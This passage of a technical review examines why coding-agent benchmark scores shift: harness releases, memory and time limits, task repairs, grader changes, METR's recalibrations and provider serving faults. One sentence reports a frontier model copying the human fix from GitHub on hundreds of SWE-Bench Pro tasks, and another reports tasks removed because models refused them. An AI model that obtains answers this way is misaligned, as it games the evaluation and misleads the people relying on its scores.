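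The pass rate ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%, with no significant trend over time (ρ = 0.208, p = 0.231). The harness may still have improved, because with 35 releases a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, and a 95% interval around this one runs from about −0.13 to 0.51.

The rise in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest ones about 668,000, an increase of 71%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues point to an 8% longer opening prompt and 18% more turns, but those two changes can't explain all of it. Each request repeats the whole history, so 18% more turns could raise the total by as much as 39%, and the longer prompt would add at most a few percentage points more. Longer tool outputs or a few very long trials may have caused the rest.

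The pass rate stayed at 26.0% from v0.1.4 to v0.1.5, released one day later, even though tokens per task rose 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900, and tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6. Of the six code changes in the release, one rewrote the file-search tools and another changed how the harness formats tool output for the model. Both passed all the project's automated tests, which check whether the software runs, not how well the agent works. These two changes seem the most likely causes of the increases, but nobody has tested v0.1.5 with either of them undone.

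A harness release can also change how the model runs. Version 0.5.1 of Qwen Code included a five-line change to the default sampling settings. Claude Code may send some subtasks to a smaller model unless the user sets the model for every call, according to Thangarajah and colleagues. Both kinds of change can happen even when the weights are kept on one's own server.

### How much of the spread is chance

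Ben Sghaier and colleagues say their second run rules out chance as an explanation for the differences between releases. They cite a statistical test that found no significant difference between the first and second runs (p = 0.478) and the fact that 87.7% of tasks had the same outcome both times.

The first reason doesn't support the claim. The test checks whether second runs tend to score higher or lower than first runs, and there's no reason they should, however noisy the scores are. The second reason is useful, but 87.7% agreement means about six of the 50 tasks flipped between runs of the same release.

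That figure makes it possible to estimate how far identical releases would spread. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) With a flip rate $f$ of 12.3% and $n = 50$ tasks, the standard deviation of the average of two runs is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\frac{0.123}{100}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

The highest and lowest of 35 draws from a normal distribution are on average about 4.2 standard deviations apart, so the scores of 35 identical releases would span about 10 points. The observed span was 16 points, and a span that wide would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

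Some of the differences between releases are therefore probably real, but chance accounts for much of the spread. Real differences with a standard deviation of about 3 points, added to the noise, would produce the observed span. This estimate assumes that every release has the same flip rate and that chance affects each trial independently. If the server ran slowly while handling one release, both of that release's runs would score lower. The two runs would still agree closely, and the span would widen even if the harness had no effect.

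The noise also makes it nearly impossible to tell which releases made a real difference. Two releases chosen in advance would have to differ by about 7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The largest gain between consecutive releases was 7 points, from 27% to 34%, but chance alone would produce a largest gain of about that size across 34 such steps.

The paper's figures for individual releases also warrant some caution, because some of them conflict. The paper gives the pass rate of v0.5.0 as both 27% and 32.5%, and the rise in tokens at v0.1.5 as both 52%, which matches the token counts, and 139%. It also calls v0.1.4 the most economical release, at 216,600 tokens per task, but reports only 170,000 for v0.1.2.

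### Which parts of Qwen Code carry the most risk

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also sorted the code changes into ten harness components and looked for links with the scores. The two components they call high-risk are context management and the layer that formats requests and parses the model's replies. Both are plausible, since all of the model's input passes through them.

The statistical evidence is weak. For the request layer, the pass rate has a correlation of −0.336 with the ratio of added to deleted lines (p = 0.049), but that ratio doesn't measure how much of the layer changed. Controlling for the overall size of the release shrinks the correlation to −0.221, which is not significant with so few releases. The result for context management is about token use, not the pass rate.

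The researchers also tested up to 270 possible links (ten components × nine kinds of change × three outcomes) twice, once for the releases and once for the steps between them. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 13 significant results in each set. They report five in the first set and six in the second. They say that they corrected for the number of tests, but the p-value of 0.049 is about what a correlation of −0.336 gives without any correction. Developers may still benefit from testing changes to these two components carefully, but this study doesn't show that they are riskier than the others.

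### Whether the time limit hid an improvement

Later releases of Qwen Code took more turns, so a fixed 600-second limit could have stopped more of their trials. If so, the flat pass rate would partly reflect the limit, and the newer releases might do better without it. The limit would also have reduced the token counts of the longest trials, so token use could have risen more than the measurements show.

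The main text doesn't report how many trials ran out of time. Depending on the release, between 6% and 48% of trials produced no patch, and timeouts could be one reason. But no release averaged more than 14.3 tool calls per task, which leaves about 42 seconds per call, so the typical trial probably finished. Failed trials averaged 13.0 tool calls and successful ones 7.2, which suggests that most of the trials near the limit were failing anyway.

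The penalty was probably small. If the extra turns pushed another 5% of trials over the limit, and a fifth of those would otherwise have succeeded, the later releases lost one percentage point. That could hide a slight improvement but not a large one. Rerunning a few early and late releases with a one-hour limit would settle the question.

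## Experiments with memory, processor and time limits

The Qwen Code experiment used the same machine and time limit for every release. Other researchers have kept the model, harness and tasks fixed and changed the limits instead. The best-known of these experiments began when Anthropic found that its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) explains how resource limits caused these errors and measures their effect on the score.

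### How a memory limit kills a container

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and a number of processors for each task. The software that runs a container has separate settings for the memory it reserves in advance (the guaranteed allocation) and the amount at which it shuts the container down (the kill threshold). Anthropic used Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over many machines, and had set both to the recommended value. Kubernetes then shut down any container that exceeded that value, even for a moment. The leaderboard's hosting service lets containers exceed it temporarily.

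A coding agent's memory use often spikes briefly. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded memory use every second while Claude Code worked on 144 bug-fixing tasks without limits. The harness itself needed a steady 185 MB or so. Test suites and package installations pushed the total up to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. In the most extreme case, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. Agents also tend to rerun the same tests, and each rerun can leave some memory occupied, so a container that stays within its limit during the first test run may exceed it and be killed during the fifth.

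Linux also has a soft memory limit, which slows a container down instead of killing it. Processor limits are similar, because a program that needs more processor time has to wait. In both cases the agent loses time, so it can still fail the task if the trial has a time limit.

### Six settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended values to no limits. It reports figures for three of the settings. Infrastructure errors are trials that ended because the container failed.

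| Kill threshold | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended value (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended value | 2.1% | just under 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended value, mostly improve reliability. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the pass rate rose by less than 2 points. Anthropic says most trials that crashed under strict limits were not on track to solve the task anyway.

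Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that no longer crashed had passed, about 2 points of this gain must have come from trials that would not have crashed under the tighter limit. The looser limit let the agent use methods that had not been possible before, which made the test easier.

The task `bn-fit-modify` shows how this happens. It involves fitting a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tighter limit therefore lowers the scores of some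 models but not others, which can change their order on a leaderboard.

The turning point is less certain than the overall effect. If both p-values come from simple comparisons of two settings, they imply a standard error of about 2.3 points. By that estimate, the rise of almost 4 points beyond the threefold limit is not significant by itself (p ≈ 0.08), and the p-value of 0.40 for the first step doesn't rule out an effect there. The first step's gain of just under 2 points would also be expected if about half of the rescued trials had succeeded, so the claim that most would have failed depends on Anthropic's inspection of those trials.

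It's also unclear how much of the gain came from memory and how much from processors, since the settings appear to have changed both. Zheng, Yang and colleagues found that agents used only about a tenth of one processor on average, which suggests memory matters more for most tasks, though compiling a large program could be an exception.

### The follow-up on SWE-bench

Anthropic then varied only the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten trials per problem at each setting. The pass rate rose with every increase in memory, but was only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic had expected a smaller effect here because these tasks need fewer resources. If about 12% of outcomes flip between identical runs, as in the earlier reruns, the standard error of this difference is about 0.7 points, so the effect is probably real but only just distinguishable from chance.

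One possible cause of the hypothetical drop from 62% to 58% on SWE-bench Verified was a move to smaller machines. The follow-up suggests that cutting memory to a fifth would explain less than half of that drop, unless the new machines had less memory than Anthropic's baseline.

Anthropic is a developer with an interest in the result, and it tested mainly its own models. It found an effect in the same direction across several Claude models, though the size varied. It says other companies' models seem to behave similarly, but it hasn't tested them rigorously. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used a threefold ceiling for its published Terminal-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that official leaderboard submissions must keep the default limits.

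### Thirteen models with and without limits

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs ran 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single harness. Each model completed five runs with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five without them.

All 13 models scored higher without the limits, by an average of 5.6 points. The researchers describe the gain as roughly 5 to 10 points, but their results range from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Flash with the limits, 62.7% to 63.6%, but led without them, 74.6% to 66.3%.

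Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time, such as `make-doom-for-mips` and `gpt2-codegolf`. If five of the 89 tasks went from never solved to always solved, the score would rise by 5.6 points. The researchers removed the memory and time limits together, so their results don't separate the two effects, although the timeouts suggest that time was the main problem.

They also point out that Alibaba's published Qwen scores come from runs without these limits, while the other developers kept the limits. A comparison of published Qwen and Claude scores therefore favours Qwen.

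### How a slow API turns into a failed task

In an invented example, an agent needs 60 steps of 12 seconds each to solve a task, so it finishes in 720 seconds, within the 900-second limit. If every step takes 30% longer, or 15.6 seconds, the agent needs 936 seconds and the limit stops it during step 58. The task then counts as unsolved, even though the model would have given the same replies.

Each step includes tool run time, which the provider doesn't affect. If the tools take 3 of the 12 seconds, API calls have to take a third longer before the agent reaches the limit.

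A slowdown only matters for trials that normally finish close to the limit. Suppose the limit is $L$, a trial normally lasts $d$ seconds, and every step becomes $s$ times as long. The pass rate then falls by at most

$$\Pr\left(\text{solved and } \frac{L}{s} < d \le L\right).$$

In the example, these are the successful trials that normally take between 692 and 900 seconds. If they make up 4% of all trials, the score could fall from 62% to 58%. The loss may be slightly smaller because the grader still checks the agent's work after a timeout. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out trials they graded passed.

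Delays can also compound. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a busy server's replies begin to exceed the harness's time limit for a request, which creates extra demand and slows the server further. The log records this as an agent failure. Evaluators can cause similar delays by running several containers on one machine. Gupta and colleagues observed that this splits the machine's network bandwidth, so downloading packages leaves less time for the task.

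Anthropic reports anecdotally that its pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because API latency follows traffic, but it hasn't measured the effect. *ARE* (2025) provides more systematic evidence from general-purpose agents on tasks with deadlines. It compared real response times with a simulation in which every action took one second, and found that response speed significantly affected the scores. *ARE* also reports lower scores when providers limited the rate of requests, but omits those results because they couldn't be reproduced.

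### Raising the time limit

Buchanan and colleagues tested how much of the score gap between two harnesses depends on time limits. They ran OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex and in Terminus 2, first with the normal limits and then with limits up to 32 times as long. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and the longer limits closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

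Terminus 2 therefore had a large disadvantage in speed and a much smaller one in what the model could eventually solve. Speed may similarly explain Codex's leads over Terminus 2 on the leaderboards. Speed matters to developers waiting for an answer, so a benchmark can reasonably reward it. But a ranking based partly on speed can change when a provider's servers get busy.

With the normal limits, more than half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, but the harnesses ran different models, so these figures don't compare the harnesses fairly. Some of those trials would have failed with any amount of time. At the longest limit, hardly any trials timed out except with the smallest models, yet some tasks remained unsolved.

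Timeouts are much rarer under generous limits. *SWE-Serve* (2026) allows 210 minutes per task, and only 0.9% of attempts failed by running out of time. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) allows five hours, and 3.8% of runs reached that limit. Those runs averaged 20.7, compared with 33.2 for the others, but difficult tasks also take longer, so the difference doesn't show how much the limit lowered scores.

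### A limit that changes behaviour without being reached

A time limit can affect an agent's score even if the agent never reaches the limit. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 long engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*, with continuous scores instead of pass or fail. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours and kept the task and tools the same. With the longer limit, it scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft-design task (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points higher on a storm-surge forecast (3.6 to 10.5).

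No run reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus 5.5 read the deadline early on and planned less work when the deadline was shorter. GLM-5.3 scored the same on the aircraft task whether it had eight hours or sixteen. Changing a limit that appears in the prompt also changes the prompt, and counting timeouts won't reveal the effect.

Which model scored higher also depended on the time limit. At an eighth of the full time or less, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points. They were level at a quarter of the full time, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit.

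### Setting limits and reading small gaps

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation and the kill threshold for every task. The kill threshold should be high enough to allow brief spikes, but low enough that any difference from the score under strict limits is within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests a threshold of three times the recommended value. Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0.

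"Within the noise" is a weak criterion, though, because doing fewer runs increases the noise and so makes more settings acceptable. An experiment with a standard error of 2.3 points has an 80% chance of detecting a 6.4-point difference, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The stricter equivalence standard that Liu and Han applied to harnesses would be safer, with a margin of, say, one point.

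Anthropic also advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps under 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. This threshold reflects ordinary statistical uncertainty plus a spread of just under 2 points between moderate resource settings. It is a reasonable rule of thumb for memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and probably a cautious one for SWE-bench. It is far too low for scores measured under different time limits, because the time limit alone accounted for most of a 20-point gap between Codex and Terminus 2.

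## Audits of changed tasks, dependencies and graders

Even if an evaluator keeps the model, harness and limits fixed, the test may differ from the one that produced last year's score. A task's container depends on software that other people maintain, and the benchmark's maintainers may also fix the task itself.

Many tasks define their container with a Dockerfile, a recipe from which each evaluator builds an image (a stored copy of the container's files). The Dockerfile for one Django task in SWE-bench requires `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, meaning version 3.3.2 or later of a supporting package. The installer picks the newest release that fits on the day of the build, so the same Dockerfile can produce different containers in March and June. Epoch AI found that SWE-bench's Dockerfiles generally leave versions open like this. They also start from `ubuntu:22.04`, an image that Ubuntu's maintainers rebuild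 with security fixes under the same name, and some then upgrade every system package.

If an online source closes, the build can fail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had to patch some Debian 11 images because the system's package sources had reached end of life, which broke the OpenCode harness's installer. Smaller differences in the environment can affect the grade without an obvious error. According to OpenAI, some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version.

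### What prebuilt images fix

Epoch AI built the images once and published them for 2,290 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, including all 500 in Verified. Every evaluator who downloads them gets the same packages, and a task from 2015 still runs even if one of its packages is no longer available online.

At release, however, every image had only the tag `latest`. The publisher can move a tag to a different image, so an evaluator who wants to pin an image needs its digest, a hash of its contents. The images also contain the package versions available when Epoch AI built them, which may differ from those the benchmark's makers used to check the tasks.

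The same image can also behave differently on different machines. In SWE-Bench Pro, one testing tool set its own number of parallel workers. It started up to 128 on small test files and crashed with a message that no tests had run. Dan and colleagues capped it at four workers on 239 tasks. They also had to leave network access on during grading because 32 tasks download something then, so those tasks can still change over time.

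### Two Node binaries in one container

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Thirteen trials failed because the agent and the grader used different copies of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser:

1. The task's image contains the copy of Node that the grader will use.
2. The harness, either Pi or OpenCode, puts another copy on the agent's path, the list of folders where the command line looks for programs.
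3. The agent rebuilds a native module, a package with compiled code that has to match the version of Node that loads it. The module now matches the harness's copy.
4. The grader starts in the same container with the image's copy of Node, loads the module and crashes.
5. The trial counts as a failure, whether or not the agent's fix was right.

Five of the 13 trials came from Kimi K3 in Pi and two from Kimi K3 in OpenCode. Kimi K3 scored 1.7 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, the only significant difference between harnesses for either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. If all seven trials had passed, the gap would have been about 1.2 points.

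In their main evaluation, Dan and colleagues copied only the agent's patch into a fresh container before grading it. That would probably have prevented these crashes, since a rebuilt module is not normally part of the patch. Without this step, a harness release that ships a different Node version could change the score even if the prompt and tools stay the same.

### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

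Terminal-Bench 2.0 used pinned, prebuilt images, but the agents it tested had internet access. Within months of release, its issue trackers had more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks with the help of AI agents. One agent collected the task files, old trial logs and user reports. Another classified any defect and proposed a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. The maintainers then decided what to change.

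Version 2.1 of the benchmark includes repairs to 28 tasks. The agents' flags were only a rough guide to which tasks needed repair. The reported precision of 57.1% and recall of 71.4% imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were among the 28 repaired.

In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve of the 28 had drifted because something outside the task changed after release (Terminal-Bench's release note gives the number as nine). Eight had an unsuitable environment or too few resources. Some tasks had more than one defect. The table shows the pass rates of some repaired tasks, averaged over the agents tested.

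| Task | Defect | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | instructions and tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | instructions and tests, environment | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| `polyglot-rust-c` | instructions and tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| `torch-tensor-parallelism` | instructions and tests, environment | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| `sam-cell-seg` | instructions and tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
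| `mteb-retrieve` | instructions and tests, drift | 15.0% | 41.7% |
| `overfull-hbox` | drift | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| `make-doom-for-mips` | drift | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Together, the 28 changes raise the average score by about 4.2 points, and the first five tasks in the table account for 3.4 of them. On these five tasks, the old tests had often rejected valid solutions from agents.

Repairing the 12 drifted tasks raised the average by only about 0.4 points, and pass rates on the eight whose only defect was drift fell by 4.6 points on average. Drift probably had little effect because it had mostly broken the reference solutions, which agents never see. Six of those eight repairs changed the reference solution, and five changed nothing else. An agent can also look for another way to do the job when a package has moved or changed, whereas a reference solution is a fixed script. The pass rates seem to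 be based on about 60 trials per task, so many of the small changes could be due to chance. However, the pass rate on `overfull-hbox` fell because a broken build had left the old grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects.

Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the reference solution to find drift, because cheaper AI auditors agreed poorly about which tasks had drifted. Rerunning catches any change that breaks the reference solution, but it would miss a new package version that makes a task easier or harder for agents while the reference solution still passes.

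Corrected versions of the same benchmark can also differ. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, had earlier released its own corrected set, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Z.ai reports that its environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One fix installed a standard package of process tools because the agent had crashed without it. Z.ai adapted the images to Claude Code, whereas version 2.1 makes no changes for a particular harness. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to match the tests, while version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Instructions that spell out what the tests check can give away part of the answer, so an agent may score differently on the two corrected sets.

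Some changes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 raise scores and others lower them. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The old grader couldn't apply its tests when an agent had edited certain files, and Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way. But the new version also blocks the internet. One frontier model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and with GitHub blocked it solved only 237 of them. Comparing total scores from the old and new versions can't show how much each change contributed.

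### Same ranks, different scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the order of the agents stayed much the same, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.958. (A value of 1 would mean an identical order.) The best-fitting line was

$$S_{2.1} = 2.1 + 1.04\,S_{2.0},$$

with scores in percent. If every agent followed this line exactly, the ranking would not change at all, but scores from the two versions would still not be comparable. An agent with 70% on version 2.0 would get about 75% on version 2.1. Another agent with 72% on version 2.1 would look better than the first one's old score, although it is really about three points worse.

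A correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents still corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places in the ranking. The correlation is high partly because the agents differ a lot in ability, so a change of a few points rarely moves an agent past more than its neighbours. Some of those swaps would have happened in an ordinary rerun.

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose three places and was more than 7 points above the line. The two weakest agents, which both scored below 40% on version 2.0, lost accuracy. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were rated hard, and repairing a hard task helps only agents that are good enough to solve it. The update's effect therefore depended on the agent, much as a harness's effect depends on the model.

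### Version 4.0

Terminal-Bench reports that its version 3.0 replaced the task set with 74 harder tasks, and that Claude Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% to 33.8%. Readers are unlikely to attribute a 50-point drop to a worse model. Score changes under version 4.0, the maintenance release that followed in August 2026, are easier to misread because that release changed less.

The Terminal-Bench release recalibrated time, memory and processor allocations, following Anthropic's method, and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. According to Terminal-Bench, frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The release also revised 19 tasks (20 by Snorkel AI's count) and removed eight: two because models refused them, two because solutions had become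 public, two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two because they were saturated. A task counts as saturated when every model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five.

Removing saturated tasks helps to separate strong models, but it lowers all their scores. A model's score of 34.4% on 74 tasks would fall to 32.6% if the maintainers removed two tasks that the model always solves. Also removing two tasks that it always refuses would raise the score to 33.5%.

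At least 47 of the 66 remaining tasks kept their instructions and tests, but comparing old and new results on those tasks alone would not be safe, because the resource limits changed too. Terminal-Bench's version rules require new runs after such a change. Under the same rules, pinning a dependency changes only the third digit of the version number, and old results stay valid. That is reasonable unless the dependency has already changed, in which case the older trials may have used a different version from the pinned one.

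### SWE-bench Verified with fewer than 500 tasks

Evaluators run between 477 and all 500 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han ran two sets that total 492 tasks. Anthropic left some tasks out when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but has since fixed them and now uses all 500. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks, which typically have tests that need network access or a repository that doesn't work with the specified package versions.

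Suppose an evaluator drops $k$ of $N$ tasks. The score then changes by

$$S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{all}} = \frac{k}{N}\,(S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{dropped}}),$$

where $S_{\text{kept}}$ and $S_{\text{dropped}}$ are the agent's pass rates on the two groups. Nothing changes if the dropped tasks are as hard as the others. The table shows the two extremes for an agent that solves 310 of the 500 tasks, or 62.0%.

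| Tasks kept | Score if it solved none of the dropped tasks | Score if it solved all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 492 | 63.0% | 61.4% |
| 489 | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| 484 | 64.0% | 60.7% |
| 477 | 65.0% | 60.2% |

The real effect is probably far smaller, because other evaluators' agents have solved 11 of Epoch AI's 16 excluded tasks at least once.

How an evaluator treats broken tasks may matter more than how many there are. Suppose none of those 16 tasks runs on the evaluator's machines, including 10 the agent would normally solve, and the agent solves 300 of the other 484. Its score is 62.0% if the broken tasks are excluded (300/484) and 60.0% if they count as failures (300/500). Switching rules would change the score by about two points, even with identical results on every task that ran.

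### METR's new figures for old models

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI agents, reports a time horizon instead of a pass rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, including 26 whose estimated human time changed. It also moved from Vivaria, METR's own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

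GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The confidence intervals are very wide, but anyone comparing the two series would see GPT-5 improve by 55%, even though the model was the same. The changes also shortened the time horizon's doubling time, measured from 2023 onwards, from 165 to 131 days.

METR ran some models on both task suites in both frameworks, which helps separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3 in minutes.

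| Task suite | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 94 | 78 |
| New | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's time horizon in both frameworks. Changing the framework lowered it on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. Two of the five models tested on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3, had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria. METR attributes most of the changes in its published figures to the new tasks and random variation.

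About a month later, the figures changed again without any new trials. METR's analysis fits a curve to each agent's results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that a human completes in time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A penalty in the fitting procedure, which METR describes as a mistake, had made all the curves too shallow. METR (2026) reports that correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates the correction to 3 March.

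The formula shows why strong models were sensitive to this. The 50% time horizon equals the 80% time horizon multiplied by $4^{1/\beta}$. If an agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is 8 hours when $\beta$ is 1 and 11.3 hours when $\beta$ is 0.8. The suite has few very long tasks to show which curve is right. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut the estimate from about 12 hours to just over 7, a larger effect than the correction had.

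### Joining two series with a bridging run

In a bridging run, an evaluator tests the same agents on the old and new versions of a benchmark at about the same time. The difference between the two scores estimates the effect of the new version and lets the evaluator convert old scores to the new scale. The comparison of 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 is a large bridging run, and its fitted line converts 2.0 scores to the 2.1 scale.

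An evaluator who tracks only one agent needs to run only that agent on both versions of a benchmark to compare their scores. Suppose the agent scores 62% on the old version in March. In May the evaluator runs it on both versions and gets 61% on the old one and 65% on the new one, so the new version adds four points. In June the agent scores 62% on the new version. That matches the March score, but it corresponds to 58% on the old version, a drop of four points.

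That estimate is noisier than a direct comparison because it uses four runs instead of two. If each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation of the estimated change is 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 if the version had stayed the same. Running each version four times in May would reduce the 3.0 to about 2.4.

The conversion also depends on several assumptions:

- The model and the rest of the agent stay the same during the bridging run. With a hosted model, it is safest to alternate between the two versions over the same days.
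- The old version still works as it did when it produced the old scores. If its dependencies have drifted, the bridge starts from a different test.
- The agents to be converted respond to the new version like the agents in the bridge. The fitted line would have underestimated Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by more than 7 points.
- Both versions measure much the same ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 78.4% and 79.3%, with Grok 4.5 highest. On version 3.0, Grok 4.5 scored lowest of the three, at 17.8%, and Opus 4.8 highest, at 21.1%.

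METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original series on its new task suite, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The ratio of new to old estimates ranged from 0.42 to 1.55, so no single factor can convert the old estimates for the remaining models. For its long-term trend, METR combined the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new figures for later models and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. But the new suite lowered the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 that METR retested. If it would also have lowered the figures for the three older models, the doubling time on the new scale is shorter than 196 days.

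Some changes don't need a bridging run. When only the grader or the analysis changes, the evaluator can apply the new method to stored results, which adds no random variation from new trials. When a release leaves some tasks and their limits unchanged, the evaluator can compare old and new scores on those tasks alone. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 61 such tasks in common with 2.0.

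## Providers' reports on quality drops in served models and agents

An evaluator can keep old versions of tasks and containers but not of the provider's servers, so usually only the provider can trace why a hosted model or agent got worse. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such drops, one about its servers and one about Claude Code, and OpenAI has published one about Codex. Neither company attributed these drops to new model weights.

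### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

| Fault | Models | Began | Ended | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 to 18, as the fix spread | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
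| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet) | not given |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus 3) | not given |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests there, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one misrouted message. The share of requests misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

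Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too. Coding agents send many requests per trial. If each request had a separate 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about a third of trials with 50 requests would include at least one reply from the wrong server. If whole trials stuck to one server, only 0.8% of trials would be affected, but most of their replies would come from the wrong server. Even if all of those trials failed, an agent that normally solves 62% of tasks would lose only half a point. At the 16% peak, it would lose 3.2 points if misrouted trials were 20 points less likely to succeed.

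The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's first public notice, in which the company reported 56.5 hours of lower quality for Opus 4.1 after an update to its serving software, on dates that match this fault.

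The faulty token selection had a longer history. At each step, the server keeps only the most probable next tokens, typically enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and picks one at random. On TPUs, ranking the tokens involves several chips.

1. The model computed the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and sometimes that token dropped out altogether.
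2. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed this at temperature 0 and added a workaround.
3. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround.
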